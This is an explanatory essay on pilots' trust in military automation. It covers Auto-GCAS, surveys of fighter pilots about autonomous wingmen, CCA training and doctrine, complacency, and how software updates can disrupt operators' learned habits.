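ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from a society of air safety investigators, reports that work on the system began by 1983 and that pilots resisted it fiercely even though it could save their lives. The slides also raise the question of whether reluctance to use automation contributed to a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed seven US Marines and four Louisiana Guardsmen. If it did, the crash would be a rare documented case of undertrust leading to deaths.

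Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about what had shaped their trust in Auto-GCAS. Avoiding false alarms mattered most. Pilots did not want a machine interfering while they flew and fought, and they became much more accepting of the system once the tests had eased that concern.

Three other things helped:

- The pilots had seen in tests that the system was highly reliable.
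- Two arrows on the head-up display move together as a collision approaches, so pilots could tell when the system was about to act.
- The wings-level pull-up was the manoeuvre pilots had learned to make themselves.

The familiar manoeuvre gives some support to the idea of cognitive congruence, although the pilots were responding to what the aircraft did, not to how the software reached its decision. The arrows convey a prediction very quickly, which suits a pilot with no time to read. But the study relied on the pilots' own accounts and did not compare versions of the system with and without each feature. Test pilots who had watched the system work repeatedly may also have trusted it more readily than other pilots would.

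The Air Force began installing Auto-GCAS in its F-16s in September 2014. Air Force Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months. In the first case, it pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. In a later case, it began to recover an F-16 whose student pilot had lost consciousness, and he woke in time to complete the recovery.

| Source | Lives and aircraft credited to the system |
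|---|---|
| ASASI, slides cleared for release in 2017 | Four saves |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, undated | 12 pilots and 11 aircraft |
| Lockheed Martin, undated | 13 pilots and 12 aircraft |

The figures probably differ because the counts date from different times. They come largely from organisations that developed the system. The individual cases are still persuasive, because an unconscious pilot heading for the ground has few other ways to survive. A full assessment would also need the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents, but Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design goal based on past accidents.

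Operational pilots have since spoken well of the system in interviews. The F-35 now has it too, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Experience with Auto-GCAS increased pilots' trust because engineers had already dealt with their main objection, that it took the controls needlessly. If it had kept doing so, more practice would probably have confirmed their distrust. Auto-GCAS also had advantages that a CCA will lack. It only has to avoid the ground, while a CCA will face enemies who try to deceive its software. When Auto-GCAS prevents a crash, the pilot's survival shows that it worked, but a drone's good decision may leave no such evidence.

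### What pilots expected of other machines

Researchers later asked 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots about two systems they had not used in operations. One would automatically prevent mid-air collisions. The other was an autonomous wingman, then only a concept, that would fly itself and take broad orders from the lead pilot, much like a CCA. The pilots read a description of each system and named what they saw as the biggest barriers to trusting it.

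They worried most that the collision-avoidance system would keep separating aircraft that were flying close together on purpose, as fighter pilots do in training and when checking each other for battle damage. They also worried that it might steer one aircraft into another in a tight formation.

The autonomous wingman raised a wider range of concerns. F-16 and F-22 pilots both expected it to add to an already heavy workload and disliked the absence of a human decision-maker. F-16 pilots also emphasised reliability, while F-22 pilots doubted it could adapt to new conditions. Their answers about the two systems partly match the official lists of barriers.

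| Official barrier | Related concern among the pilots |
|---|---|
| Non-human problem-solving | No human decision-maker in the cockpit |
| Weak awareness of itself or its surroundings | Inability to adapt to new conditions |
| Low transparency | Not knowing its status, abilities and limits |
| Poor understanding of common goals | Not knowing its intent |
| Poor interfaces | The work of communicating with it and leading it |
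| Systems that learn | Not among the main concerns |
| Lack of joint training | Not among the main concerns |
| Not a separate barrier on either list | Interference, workload, hacking and unreliability |

The last row contains some of the pilots' strongest objections. The official lists mostly cover what makes a machine hard to understand, but pilots also asked whether it would work and whether it would get in their way. They would still object to a transparent wingman if it needed constant attention.

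Learning and training were not among the pilots' main concerns, but they may matter just as much. The pilots were responding to a short description and had no experience of a wingman that changed after an update. They also saw clear benefits, such as sending the machine on the most dangerous tasks.

The researchers noticed that pilots seemed to want the wingman to think and respond like a person. They suggested it might be better to combine the different strengths of pilot and machine, and to use joint training that pushes the machine to its limits so that pilots learn the rules behind its behaviour.

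After the interviews, an expert showed most of the pilots a film of the collision-avoidance system succeeding in a high-speed test at close range. Their trust appeared to rise almost at once. The researchers reported this only as an anecdote and recommended showing failures too. The quick rise is encouraging, but it is also a reason for caution, because one successful test is very little evidence of reliability.

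### Simulators, exercises and doctrine in 2026

Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, was already arguing in 2022 that operators should take part in developing the CCA from the start. Losey reported her view that the aircraft's value in combat would depend more on teamwork with people than on its weapons or sensors.

Frank Kendall, the former Air Force Secretary, told a Mitchell Institute audience in July 2026 that simulators are the best place for operators to learn to use CCAs, because they can complete far more trials there. Pilots fight a battle together from cockpits whose sensors show simulated friends and enemies. According to Military Times, Kendall said the side with CCAs was winning heavily without losing any crewed fighters. The result is encouraging, but it depends on how well the simulator represents the drones' faults and the enemy's attempts to exploit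 them.

Kendall also looked forward to seeing CCAs in Red Flag, the Air Force's main large-scale air combat exercise. He worried that the service might use early setbacks there as an excuse to back away from the aircraft. But setbacks are the most useful part of an exercise for operators who need to learn a machine's limits, so commanders would do well to plan for some and tell crews to expect them.

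A study in which fighter pilots worked with several drones, one of them unreliable, suggests that one drone's failures need not ruin pilots' trust in the whole fleet. In PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, the researcher Joseph Lyons says there was no evidence that bad experiences with one machine worsened pilots' views of similar ones, though he wants others to repeat the study. The unreliable drone did increase the pilots' workload.

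Whether this separation is sensible depends on the fault. If one drone has a damaged sensor, pilots are right to keep trusting the rest. If its software misjudges boundaries, every drone with that software may do the same, and pilots should trust them all less. Trainers therefore have to tell pilots what caused a failure as well as let them see it.

*Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. According to the CCA test pilot who wrote *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Air Force headquarters is revising its flying publications to accommodate autonomous aircraft, and an Experimental Operations Unit is beginning to put CCAs into operators' hands. The pilot wants new guidance to prepare operators for surprises and make clear when they are responsible for what the machine does. The pilot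 argues that operators will have no reason to trust the machine without such guidance.

### When safe practice breeds complacency

Operators may stop checking a system that has worked repeatedly. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots who believed Auto-GCAS would always save them might fly more aggressively, or even use it as a combat tool. The arrows on the display could encourage this by showing how close to the ground a pilot can safely go.

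Some extra risk-taking would not cancel the system's benefit. Suppose pilots would have 100 crashes of this kind without the system, and it prevents 98 of them. If bolder flying doubled the number of dangerous dives, there would be four crashes instead of two, still far fewer than 100. Bolder flying would be much more dangerous if the system were faulty or switched off, or if the pilot moved to an aircraft without it.

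Automation can also contribute to the kind of accident that Auto-GCAS prevents. In November 2026, a US safety committee for general aviation, which includes most private flying, warned that relying too much on autopilots and losing hand-flying skills can lead to fatal crashes into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). Pilots who supervise drones may face a similar problem if they seldom practise taking over.

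Realistic rehearsal alone does not solve this, because failures may be too rare to appear. If a drone fails once in 200 missions, a crew that rehearses 20 missions has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Instructors could insert four failures so that the crew learns to recognise and handle them. They would also have to explain that the real rate is much lower, or the crew might leave a good drone unused.

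### When an update changes the machine

Experience with a machine is useful only while it keeps behaving in roughly the same way. Kendall described flying in an F-16 that an AI system could control. Military Times reports that testers collected data on each flight, ran a million simulations and adjusted the software overnight before flying again the next day. This improves a test aircraft quickly, but what a pilot learns on one flight may be a poor guide to how the aircraft behaves on the next.

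Even an improvement to the machine can make the team perform worse. In this invented example, an operator who is right 80 per cent of the time has learned to rely on the machine in clear weather and ignore it in haze. Half the cases occur in clear weather and half in haze.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's accuracy in clear weather | 95% | 75% |
| Machine's accuracy in haze | 60% | 95% |
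| Machine's overall accuracy | 77.5% | 85% |
| Team's accuracy with the operator's old habit | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| Team's accuracy if the operator relies on it only in haze | 70% | 87.5% |

The machine improves by 7.5 points, but the team does 10 points worse until the operator learns to reverse a habit built over months of practice. A notice that overall accuracy had risen would worsen the problem by encouraging the operator to keep that habit.

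Testers could reduce this risk by running the old and new versions on the same recorded cases and listing those where the decisions differ. Crews could then practise those cases before the next mission instead of repeating the whole course. If the decisions differed in 50 of 1,000 cases, and 40 of those were in haze, instructors could start with the haze cases.

Learning during a mission is harder to manage, because no one issues a new version and the operator may not know that anything has changed. The Defense Science Board described two options, letting the machine continue to learn within set bounds or limiting it to behaviour it had already learned. This limit keeps the operator's experience relevant but prevents the machine from adapting to an enemy's new tactic until it returns to base.

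The board also considered rapid upgrades vital to keeping a military advantage, and recommended modular software so that engineers could replace one part without retesting the whole system. Operators, however, learn how the whole machine behaves. Replacing a drone's vision module might change where it flies even if its route-planning code stays the same, because the planner would react to vehicles that the old module had missed.
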